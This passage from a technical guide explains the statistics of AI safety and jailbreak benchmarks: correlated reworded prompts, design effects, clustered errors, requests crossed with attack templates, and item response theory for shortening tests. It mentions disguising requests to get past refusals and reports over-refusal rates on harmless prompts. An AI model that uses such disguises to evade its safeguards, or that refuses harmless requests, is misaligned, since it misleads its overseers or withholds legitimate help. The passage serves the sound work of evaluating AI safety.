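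Three of the four rewordings came from the same machine-translation tools, which may make them more alike than rewordings from separate sources. But the new failures don't all come from translation. The indirect questions, which a language model wrote, exposed new failures on their own in 4.6% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.1% to GPT-4o-mini and 1.1% to DeepSeek-V3.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their five wordings are not a sample from any defined population of wordings, so the figures of 53% and 85% describe only this set. The five wordings together find 100% of the failures only because the total counts just the failures they found. A sixth wording that exposed more failures would lower all of these percentages. Zhou and colleagues still advise testers to budget for roughly three wordings, but their warning means the results don't support this as a general rule.

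The instability also affects harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too much, and found that models refused 6% to 18% of them only after rewording. The harmless and harmful prompts cover different topics, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable. In *Mood Matters* (2026), which compared sentence forms, models refused 100% of harmful requests phrased as commands and 98% of those phrased as statements. These two forms also drew the most refusals of harmless requests, at 25% and 30%. A wording that makes a model look safer may therefore just make it refuse more requests, whether harmful or harmless.

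### What correlation does to precision

For a tester estimating a failure rate, the important property of related prompts is the within-group correlation, ρ. Let p be the overall rate of unsafe replies, and let q be the chance that one wording of a request draws an unsafe reply when another wording of it has done so. Then

ρ = (q − p) / (1 − p).

If all wordings of a request always get the same label, q is 1 and so is ρ. If the label on one wording doesn't help predict the label on another, q equals p and ρ is 0.

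The results above allow a rough estimate of ρ. One wording finds 53% of the failing requests on average and two find 73%, so both wordings find the same 53 + 53 − 73 = 33%. When one wording gets an unsafe reply, another therefore does too about 33/53, or 62%, of the time. The average rate of unsafe replies across models and wordings is about 11%, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.6.

The correlation differs between models. Requests that defeat Gemini 2.5 Flash in at least one of the five wordings do so in 3.4 of them on average, compared with 1.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures imply a ρ above 0.5 for Flash and no higher than about 0.5 for Pro.

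To see how ρ affects precision, suppose each request has m wordings and each label has variance σ². The variance of the sum of the m labels contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced it for samples drawn in groups. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of prompts.

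Here is the calculation for 370 requests in five wordings each, assuming an unsafe rate of 10%.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of prompts | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,850 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1,321 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 841 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 544 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 402 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 370 | 3.1 |

At a ρ of 0.6, the 1,480 additional prompts improve precision as much as 174 new requests would. Further wordings soon stop helping, because the effective number approaches the number of requests divided by ρ as m grows. That limit is 617 here, so even a thousand wordings per request would leave a margin of 2.4 points. The last row depends on the same assumption as Jin and colleagues' figure of 162 for FUSE.

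*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same correction to red-teaming collections that generate many prompts from a few templates. Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. With 25 prompts per group and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the same as for five wordings with a ρ of 0.6.

Correlations can also be much stronger than 0.6. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90 and the design effect was about 40, so the benchmark gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate the three leading models.

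### Clustered standard errors

The design-effect formula assumes groups of equal size and a single value of ρ. A clustered standard error needs neither. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it whenever questions come in related groups. Score each unsafe reply 1 and each safe reply 0, and subtract the overall average from every score. Add up these deviations within each group, square each group's total, and sum the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum divided by the number of prompts:

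SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² ],

where s_ic is the score of prompt i in group c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of prompts.

Suppose the overall unsafe rate is 10%, and all five wordings of one request draw unsafe replies. Each reply deviates from the overall rate by 0.9, so the deviations total 4.5, and the square of that total is 20.25. The ordinary formula squares the five deviations separately and adds them, which gives only 4.05. If only one of the five wordings draws an unsafe reply, the deviations total 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the square is 0.25, compared with 0.85 under the ordinary formula. A group of wordings therefore widens the error bar when its labels agree and narrows it when they conflict.

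Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three tests of ability. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary error on one reading test and 3.05 times on another. The third test, MGSM, is the closest to a set of reworded requests because it has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Its clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary error, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.3.

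The formula also works for comparing two models on the same prompts if each score is replaced by the difference between the two models' scores. Taking the difference largely removes the effect of a request being hard for both models. The differences are then correlated only to the extent that the gap between the models is similar across wordings of the same request, so the design effect for a ranking can differ from the one for a failure rate.

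Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups, below which the error bars tend to be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors can fail in small evaluations, and proposes a Bayesian model of the groups as an alternative.

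They also fail when a model gives no unsafe replies, because every deviation is then zero, which makes the standard error zero too. With no unsafe replies to 1,850 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.16% if the prompts were independent and 0.81% if the five wordings of each request always drew the same label.

Kaur advises against putting the effective number of prompts into the standard formula for such a limit, because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a documentation page for the evaluation software Inspect, the software can take a similar shortcut by calculating an approximate interval, called a Wilson interval, from an effective number based on the clustered standard error. This is convenient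 when there are some failures, but when there are none the standard error is zero, which gives no usable effective number.

### When requests are crossed with attacks

Many collections combine every request with each of several attack templates, which are reusable ways of disguising a request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 264 requests and 11 attacks. Combining them all gives 2,904 prompts per model.

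Each of these prompts shares its request with 10 others and its attack with 263 others. If an attack works unusually well on a model, it raises the failure rate across all 264 requests. Grouping the prompts by request doesn't account for this, because it treats two uses of the same attack on different requests as independent. Zhou and colleagues' collection has the same structure, with 370 requests and five types of wording, and DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate ranged from 6.8% to 20.0% across the types.

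Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula for such designs. For R requests and T attacks, with one reply to each prompt and one scorer, it reduces to

variance of the average = V_request/R + V_attack/T + V_rest/(RT).

V_request measures how much failure rates differ between requests, and V_attack measures how much they differ between attacks. V_rest covers all other variation, including requests that are vulnerable only to particular attacks. Adding requests shrinks the V_request and V_rest terms but does not change V_attack/T.

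An invented example with 264 requests and 11 attacks shows the size of the effect. Suppose the overall unsafe rate is about 18%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between attacks and 21 points between requests. The 10-point figure is plausible for this benchmark, where average rates for categories of attack ran from 12.0% to 35.7%.

| Grouping the error bar accounts for | 95% margin of error (points) |
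|---|---|
| None (2,904 independent prompts) | 1.4 |
| By request only | 2.8 |
| By attack only | 6.0 |
| By request and by attack | 6.5 |

Doubling the number of requests would cut the last margin only from 6.5 points to 6.2, while doubling the number of attacks would cut it to 5.0. The 6.5 may itself be an underestimate, since 11 attacks are too few to estimate V_attack well.

The appropriate row depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's 2026 guidance on statistical models, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and says they need different calculations. The same distinction applies to attacks. The margin is 2.8 points for a claim about these 11 attacks alone, because it needs no attack term. A claim about attacks in general needs the full 6.5 points, and also requires the 11 to resemble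 a random sample of attacks. Maple and colleagues instead chose the configuration of each attack that was most successful in preliminary tests. Error bars can't correct for that selection, or for the 
selection of Zhou and colleagues' five wordings.

A tester can estimate the combined margin by resampling. In the method from *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007), the tester draws requests at random with replacement, draws attacks separately in the same way, and recalculates the failure rate from the prompts that pair a drawn request with a drawn attack. The spread of the results over many repetitions gives the margin. This margin is approximate. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) notes that Peter McCullagh showed in 2000 that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed groups. The alternative is a mixed model, which NIST demonstrates.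 It estimates the separate variances directly but makes more assumptions about the data.

The prompts usually also share a scorer, and adding prompts doesn't reduce its errors. Maple and colleagues checked theirs against 859 human-labelled replies, but these came from only 15 requests. The scorer wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, the measured unsafe rate would average at least about 38%, even for perfectly safe models. The measured rate under attack was 18.65%, so those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, and its true unsafe rate is more uncertain than any of the margins above suggest.

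### Precision and discovery

The table below uses the earlier example of 370 requests with an unsafe rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.6. It also shows the average share of failures that Zhou and colleagues found with each number of wordings.

| Wordings per request | Prompts | Effective number | 95% margin of error (points) | Share of failing requests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 | 370 | 3.1 | 53% |
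| 2 | 740 | 463 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 1,110 | 505 | 2.6 | 85% |
| 4 | 1,480 | 529 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 5 | 1,850 | 544 | 2.5 | 100% |

Going from one wording to five reduces the margin of error by less than a fifth but nearly doubles the number of failing requests found. A request that fails in only one of its five wordings adds only one failure to the 1,850 labels being averaged, but for someone looking for failing requests, it counts as much as one that fails in all five.

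In the example, a new request has a 10% chance of revealing a failure, while a second wording of an old request has a 3.6% chance, p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), of revealing one that the first wording missed. A tester who wants to find as many failing requests as possible should therefore prefer new requests while comparable ones are available. But rewording is still needed to test whether a model will help with one particular harm. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, only further attempts at that request can show whether the refusal depends on the phrasing.

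A tester who uses several wordings should report more than one figure, because the two purposes need different ones. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends giving the success rate for each variant of an attack, the average, the best, and the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeds. Adding variants can raise that last share but never lower it, so a model tested with ten wordings may look worse than an equally safe model tested with five. The share is comparable between models only if they all received the same wordings.

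## How is the information in a single prompt calculated?

The effective number of prompts corrects for overlap but otherwise treats every prompt as equally useful. That suits a failure rate, which is a plain average. But for ranking models, some prompts are much more useful than others because they better separate safer models from less safe ones, and a prompt that helps to place one model may be useless for another. Item response theory (IRT), which psychometricians developed for exams, gives a way to calculate how much each prompt helps.

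### The two-parameter model

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the same version of IRT to eight safety benchmarks that Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted to six. This version, the two-parameter logistic model or 2PL, gives the probability that a language model responds safely to a prompt:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

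Here θ is the ability of the language model, b is the difficulty of the prompt and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a safe reply is one half. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a safe reply by e^a, which is 7.4 when discrimination is 2 and 1.6 when it is 0.5. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty therefore responds safely 88% of the time to the prompt with a discrimination of 2 and 62% of the time to the one with 0.5.

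A program fits the 2PL by searching for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain the ones and zeros in the response matrix. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the two studies assume that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the invented matrix of five models, the nerve-agent prompt would get a very low difficulty and the fake-review prompt a very high one.

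A simpler version of IRT assumes that all prompts have the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it on all eight benchmarks, since the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each. More complex versions add parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips. By one standard criterion (AIC), the guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, and adding the slip parameter as well did not improve it on any.

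The formula for a prompt's information goes back to the psychometrician Frederic Lord in the 1960s. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), Lalor, Wu and Yu brought difficulty and discrimination into the testing of language systems, estimating both from human answers. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues estimated both parameters from the answers of the systems on a reading-comprehension leaderboard.

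### Fisher information and the standard error

A reply is informative if it can move the estimate of a model's ability. Let x be 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. The logarithm of the reply's probability is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P), and its slope with respect to θ simplifies to a(x − P). A safe reply gives a positive slope, which pulls the estimate up, and an unsafe reply pulls it down. At the true ability the slope averages zero, because x averages P. A variable that is either 0 or 1 has variance P(1 − P), so the variance of the slope is

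I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

This variance is the prompt's Fisher information. It is largest when safe and unsafe replies are equally likely and close to zero when the tester could have predicted whether the reply would be safe.

| Ability minus difficulty | P(safe) at a = 2 | Information at a = 2 | P(safe) at a = 0.5 | Information at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.063 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 62% | 0.059 |
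| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 73% | 0.049 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 82% | 0.037 |

For a model whose ability matches the sharp prompt's difficulty, that prompt gives as much information as sixteen of the blunt ones. For a model three units away in either direction, it gives about a quarter as much as one blunt prompt, so a prompt that is far too hard for a model is as uninformative as one that is far too easy. Rodriguez and colleagues cite an old name for the trade-off between sharp and blunt prompts, the bandwidth-fidelity dilemma. A question can measure a narrow range of ability accurately or a wide range inaccurately.

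If a model's replies are independent given its ability, the variances add up, and the information in a set of prompts is the sum over its members. The standard error of the estimated ability is

SE = 1/√(ΣI).

Ten of the best prompts in the table, each with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, have a total Fisher information of 10, which gives a standard error of 0.316. Each additional prompt of this kind contributes the same information but lowers the standard error by less than the one before. The second lowers it by 0.29, and the eleventh lowers it by 0.015, to 0.302. Halving the error from 0.316 would take 40 prompts in all.

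These figures use the replies alone. Spagliardi and colleagues also give a formula that adds 1 to the sum to account for the assumed normal distribution of abilities. With that formula, ten prompts give a standard error of 0.302 and eleven give 0.289.

A ranking involves many models, so the tester also needs to combine a prompt's information across them. Rodriguez and colleagues add it up. Spagliardi and colleagues also try picking the prompt that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors, and the two rules can select different prompts. Suppose one prompt adds 1.0 to the information for a model that already has 10, and another adds 0.5 for a model that has only 1. The first prompt has the larger total information, but the second would be chosen under the standard-error rule because it lowers a standard error by 0.18, compared with 0.015 for the first.

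By the same arithmetic, a benchmark measures its safest models imprecisely. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time on Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people. The 2PL gave these 67 models abilities from 1.19 to 6.06, which Spagliardi and colleagues consider finer resolution than the raw score offers. But when P is close to 1, P(1 − P) is close to 1 − P, so the total information is roughly the expected number of unsafe replies, each weighted by a². If every prompt had a discrimination of 1, and leaving aside the assumed distribution, the standard error would be at least 0.15 for a model with 43 unsafe replies and at least 1 for a model with one. The difference between two such models may well be real, but the order among the very safest depends on one or two replies.

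### What duplicates do to the standard error

Adding up the information from different prompts is valid only under local independence, the assumption that a model's replies are independent of one another given its ability θ. This means that the joint probability P(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) is the product of the probabilities P(xᵢ | θ).

Suppose a tester copies the ten best prompts, and each copy draws the same reply as its original. The total information doubles to 20 and the reported standard error falls from 0.316 to 0.224, even though the tester has learned nothing and the ability that best fits the replies is unchanged.

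Near-copies cause a smaller error of the same kind. If the replies to each original and its near-copy have a correlation r beyond what ability explains, the true standard error is √((1 + r)/20), which is 0.245 when r is 0.2 and 0.274 when r is 0.5. The factor 1 + r is the design effect for groups of two.

However, r is a different quantity from the ρ of about 0.6 inferred from Zhou and colleagues' five wordings. Part of that correlation arises because some requests succeed against many models in any wording, and IRT already accounts for this through difficulty. Local independence fails only when a model does better or worse on both wordings than its ability and their difficulties predict.

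Near-copies are one of several causes. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) includes among them asking the same question twice in slightly different words and grouping questions that measure different things. A model that is particularly weak on self-harm will fail several self-harm prompts together, even if no two are alike.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically violate the assumption because their replies change with phrasing, settings and context, while a benchmark usually phrases each question only one way. Only some of these changes would appear as dependence between prompts. A system prompt that makes a model more cautious everywhere would mostly raise its estimated ability, but a weakness to indirect questions would make its replies to all the indirect questions deviate together.

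Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, from 1984, detects when the results of two prompts deviate together from their predicted values. For each model and prompt, the tester subtracts the predicted probability of a safe reply from the actual result, scored 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Q3 is the correlation of these differences, called residuals, between the two prompts across models.

The subtraction matters because any two good prompts have correlated columns. Suppose half of the models respond safely to each of two prompts with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and the replies are independent within each half. The two columns have a correlation of 0.64, but the residuals have a correlation of zero, so each prompt adds its full information. A tester who deleted one prompt because the columns were correlated would lose half the information. If the second prompt were an exact copy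 of the first, both correlations would be 1.

Researchers disagree on how large Q3 must be to indicate a problem, and Christensen and colleagues found published cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7. They recommend simulating many response matrices from the fitted model, which assumes local independence, to see how large Q3 gets by chance. In their simulations of 10 to 20 questions and 200 to 1,000 people, a Q3 value more than 0.2 above the average of all pairs generally indicated dependence.

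A pair's Q3 is compared with the average because Q3 tends to be slightly negative even for independent questions, since the two replies feed into the ability estimate and so distort the residuals. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for overlap among grading criteria, avoids this by leaving both criteria out when it estimates ability.

The 0.2 guideline does not carry over to safety benchmarks, which have far fewer models than exams have candidates. With 77 models, the number Spagliardi and colleagues had for HarmBench, about 4% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance, or roughly 3,000 of the 79,800 pairs that HarmBench's 400 prompts form. With 29 models, the share would be around 15%.

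Tests of ability offer larger samples of models. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) calculated Q3 on five such tests, using between 3,467 and 4,680 models. The share of question pairs with a Q3 more than 0.20 above the average ranged from 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, to 2.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. They think shared templates or topics are the likely cause, and conclude that local independence holds reasonably well. But a small share of pairs can still involve most of the questions. If the 2.1% held across all 627 TruthfulQA questions in the study, the average question would be in about 13 such pairs.

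Two prompts can also have a high Q3 because the model fits other prompts poorly. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, points out that tests of this kind assume that the fitted model holds for every question, so a misfit elsewhere can make a pair look dependent when it isn't.

More common checks of fit would miss duplicates. Spagliardi and colleagues compared the predicted and observed share of safe replies to each prompt and found a typical error of at most 0.04 on every benchmark. A benchmark made up entirely of copies could pass that check just as easily, because copying a prompt does not change its share of safe replies.

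A tester who finds a dependent pair of prompts can merge them instead of deleting one. Christensen and colleagues reanalyzed teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on an ADHD questionnaire. The items "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn" had a Q3 of 0.34. In simulations, the largest Q3 in a dataset exceeded 0.24 only 1% of the time. Merging the dependent items gave a better fit and more information than deleting any of them. A tester could likewise score two near-copies as one prompt with zero, one or two safe replies.

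### Mutual information

Fisher information describes a prompt at a single value of ability. Mutual information instead measures how much a reply can be expected to reduce the tester's whole uncertainty about ability. It builds on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a reply is. For a reply with probability p of being safe, the entropy is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. The mutual information between ability and the reply X is

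I(θ; X) = H(X) − H(X | θ),

where H(X | θ) is the unpredictability that would remain if the tester knew the ability.

In the Q3 example with two halves of models, the reply to the first prompt has an entropy of 1 bit before any test. If the tester knew which half a model belonged to, 0.47 bits would remain, so the reply provides 0.53 bits about ability. After that reply, the second prompt adds 0.21 bits if its reply is independent of the first given ability, and nothing if it is a copy of the first prompt. This added amount is the conditional mutual information, I(θ; X_new | X_old), the closest mathematical counterpart to marginal information.

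It detects the copy only if the tester knows how the two prompts behave together. A tester who calculates it from the 2PL assumes local independence again and credits the copy with 0.21 bits. The alternative is to count how often each combination of replies occurs. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses such counts to decide which language models to combine. With prompts, the data soon become too sparse for this method, since ten prompts have 1,024 possible combinations of replies and the largest safety matrix described so far has 192 models.

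Conditional entropy, H(X_new | X_old), is easier to estimate because it doesn't involve ability, but it includes noise as well as information. In the example, it is 0.68 bits for the second prompt, 0.47 of which is noise. A prompt that every model answered at random would have the maximum entropy of 1 bit and provide no information about ability.

Fisher information and mutual information rank prompts similarly when the tester already knows the ability fairly precisely. Both are related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well replies distinguish one ability from another. *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* (2025) proves that for two abilities a small distance ε apart, the divergence is approximately ½I(θ)ε². *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) shows that mutual information can be written as an average of such divergences over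 the abilities the tester still considers possible. If those abilities are all close together, prompts with more Fisher information therefore also have more mutual information.

When the tester is less certain of a model's ability, Fisher information and mutual information can favor different prompts. Suppose a model's estimated ability is 3, but there is a 10% chance that its true ability is −1. At the estimate, an easy, highly discriminating prompt (a = 2, b = 0) has a Fisher information of only 0.01, while a harder, less discriminating prompt (a = 0.5, b = 3) has 0.063, so a tester using Fisher information would choose the harder one. But a model at −1 would give an unsafe reply to the easy prompt 88% of the time, while a model at 3 almost never would, so the easy prompt has the higher mutual information, at 0.36 bits compared with 0.04.

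Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice, at least early in a test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that choosing questions by Fisher information underperformed in small samples, and they suspect that unstable ability estimates were the cause. *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) cites 1999 simulations in which Kullback–Leibler information worked better than Fisher information for choosing questions, but only in some settings.

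Neither measure is designed to predict the results of skipped tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studied that problem for whole benchmarks, using 11 tables of published scores to compare rules for choosing a few benchmarks from which to predict a new model's scores on the rest. Where there was enough data to estimate the correlations, rules that chose benchmarks by how well they represented the others predicted better than rules based on entropy or on mutual information between the chosen and unchosen scores.

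Smola explains the result with three near-duplicate chemistry tests and one test unrelated to any other. After one chemistry test is chosen, the entropy rule picks the unrelated test because its score is the hardest to predict, even though it doesn't help predict the other scores. The mutual-information rule eventually picks a second chemistry test because the third one predicts it so well. For a tester who wants to reproduce a full benchmark's score, the most informative prompts are therefore not necessarily the right ones to keep.

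### How discrimination is spread across safety benchmarks

A prompt's information grows with the square of its discrimination, so a benchmark's usefulness for ranking depends heavily on its most discriminating prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues measured the spread of discrimination across prompts with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average.

The last column below converts this into the share of information that the most discriminating tenth of the prompts would provide if each prompt were tested on a model whose ability exactly matched the prompt's difficulty. The shares are only illustrative because they assume that discriminations follow a log-normal distribution, which was Spagliardi and colleagues' starting assumption.

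| Benchmark | Prompts | Models | Coefficient of variation | Information in the sharpest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 0.46 | 34% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 0.61 | 44% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 0.69 | 49% |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 0.92 | 61% |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | 0.93 | 62% |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 0.97 | 64% |

The last three benchmarks have many prompts with low discrimination and a few with very high discrimination. A tester could skip most of their prompts and lose little ability to rank these models. The reduction should be smaller on SimpleSafetyTests, where the prompts are more alike, although Spagliardi and colleagues found that the coefficient of variation only roughly predicts how much careful selection helps.

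Two of the three highest figures come from 29 models, too few to estimate thousands of discrimination values well. SafetyBench and WMDP are also multiple-choice tests, where a model can pick the safe option by chance, and the 2PL does not account for such guesses. The figures also depend on which models were tested. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that discrimination is not a fixed property of a prompt, and that a prompt separating today's models may not separate the next generation.

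A long tail also means that the ranking depends on relatively few prompts, so a scoring error on one of them distorts the ranking more than an error on another prompt would. Mislabeled questions tend not to be among the most informative. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that tests of 100 questions chosen by Fisher information contained 0.01 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random tests of the same length.

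Discrimination can be negative, which means that better models do worse on the question. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed for negative values and inspected 60 questions from their leaderboard by hand. Those with negative discrimination were much more likely to be faulty. The fitting methods in the two safety studies permit only positive values, so they can't be used to find faulty prompts this way. If a scorer mistakes careful partial answers for compliance, safer models may fail a prompt more often than less safe ones, but the fit will give that prompt a discrimination near zero, and it will look uninformative rather than faulty.

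A simple check is to correlate the models' scores on each prompt with their total scores. Li and colleagues do this before fitting and discard every question with a correlation below 0.1. In a safety benchmark, a tester should read the prompts with negative correlations, and the replies to them, before discarding anything.

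## How few prompts can reproduce a full benchmark's result?

Ten or twenty well-chosen prompts can often rank a varied group of models in nearly the same order as a benchmark of several hundred. A random draw of fifty to a few hundred prompts often does about as well, so careful choice matters less than the first result suggests. These findings mostly concern ranking. Estimating a failure rate from a short test usually requires a further correction, and a test of ten prompts can reveal at most ten failures.

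Researchers first shortened tests of models' abilities. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that 100 selected questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions. Metabench, a later system, chose questions by Fisher information and predicted full scores with an average error of 1.5%, according to Wang and colleagues. Both systems give every model the same questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) instead chooses each question based on the model's answers so far, a method borrowed from adaptive exams for people.

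### Adapting the test to each model

An adaptive test starts by assuming that the model has an average ability, set at 0, and calculates the Fisher information of every unused prompt at that ability. It sends the model the most informative prompt, gets a label from the scorer, re-estimates the ability from all the replies so far, and uses the new estimate to choose the next prompt. In the version that Spagliardi and colleagues tested, this stops after a set number of prompts.

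The program needs the difficulty b and discrimination a of every prompt in advance. Its estimate is the ability θ that satisfies

θ = Σ a(x − P),

where x is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, and P is the predicted probability of a safe reply at θ. The θ on the left comes from the assumed normal distribution of abilities, which pulls the estimate back toward 0.

Suppose a pool contains five prompts. The last three columns show the information each unused prompt would give at the start of each step.

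| Prompt | Discrimination | Difficulty | Step 1 (ability 0) | Step 2 (ability 0.52) | Step 3 (ability 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | **1.00** | used | used |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | **0.80** | used |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 | **0.49** |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| E | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

1. The program runs prompt A, and the model responds safely. The equation becomes θ = 2(1 − P), which gives an ability of 0.52.
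2. Prompt B is now the most informative. The model responds safely again, and the estimate rises to 1.10.
3. Prompt C is next, and this time the reply is unsafe. The estimate falls back to 1.00.

The standard error, which takes the assumed distribution into account, starts at 1 and falls to 0.75, 0.65 and then 0.59. If the model had failed prompt A, its estimate would have dropped to −0.52 and the program would have chosen the easy prompt E next.

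Different models therefore receive different prompts, so the tester can't compare their raw failure counts. A model that fails one of three hard prompts may be safer than one that passes three easy ones. The ability estimate takes the difficulty of each prompt into account.

The loop does not avoid near-copies. Suppose the pool also held a reworded copy of prompt B with the same difficulty and discrimination. After step 2, the copy's information would be 0.99, twice that of prompt C, so the program would run it next, even if the model were certain to respond to it as it did to B. A tester should remove near-copies from the pool first, or let the program run only one prompt from each group of near-copies.

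### Choosing one subset for every model

A fixed subset is easier to use because the tester chooses it once and anyone can then run it without special software. Spagliardi and colleagues compared several ways to choose the subset, all of which require a response matrix from models already run on the full benchmark.

Two of these methods combine a prompt's Fisher information across models, as described earlier. The simplest keeps the prompts with the highest totals, but those prompts may all suit the same models and measure the others poorly. The greedy method repeatedly adds the prompt that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors, so once the subset measures one group of models well, it starts adding prompts that suit other models. A third method takes prompts in turn from four difficulty bands. All three, like the adaptive test, fail to detect near-copies.

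The anchor-point method selects prompts whose columns in the response matrix resemble many other columns. Spagliardi and colleagues define the distance between two prompts as 1 minus the correlation between their columns. A clustering program then picks the subset that minimizes the total distance from every prompt to its nearest selected prompt, and each selected prompt is weighted in the score by the number of prompts it represents.

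In the invented matrix of five models and six prompts, the nerve-agent and fake-review prompts drop out because each gets the same result from every model. The best two anchors from the other four prompts are the forged prescription, which stands for three prompts, and the phishing command, which stands only for itself. The forged prescription represents the religious insult, whose column is identical, and the phishing question. The phishing question is a near-copy of the phishing command, but its column has a correlation of 0.67 with the forged prescription and −0.17 with the command. The two anchors give exactly the right failure rate on the four prompts for every model except B. Model B appears to fail none of them because its only failure was on the phishing question.

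Another option is to keep the prompts on which models disagree most. Spagliardi and colleagues measure disagreement by the entropy of the share of models that respond safely, which is highest when the models split evenly. This is easy to calculate, but each prompt is scored separately, so the scores can't show which prompts are redundant. In the invented matrix, the four remaining prompts all score 0.97 bits, even though two of them are interchangeable.

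These methods all favor prompts that models respond to differently, which suits a ranking. Maple and colleagues chose prompts differently for their jailbreak benchmark, which tests whether disguising a request can trick a model that normally refuses it. They ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and looked for clearly hazardous requests that the systems handled safely often enough for an attack to change the result. Human reviewers then favored short, direct prompts that would survive rewriting, and the final set has 264 prompts, 24 from each of 11 hazard categories. A prompt that nearly every model refuses in its undisguised form would be of little use for ranking models, but it could be a good starting point for an attack.

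### Choosing prompts before any model has run them

A new collection has no response matrix. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, chose test questions from their text alone, using a rule called facility location. The value of a subset A is

f(A) = Σ_i max_{j∈A} w_ij,

where w_ij is the similarity between the embeddings of questions i and j. Each question in the full collection counts as covered to the extent that it resembles its closest match in the subset.

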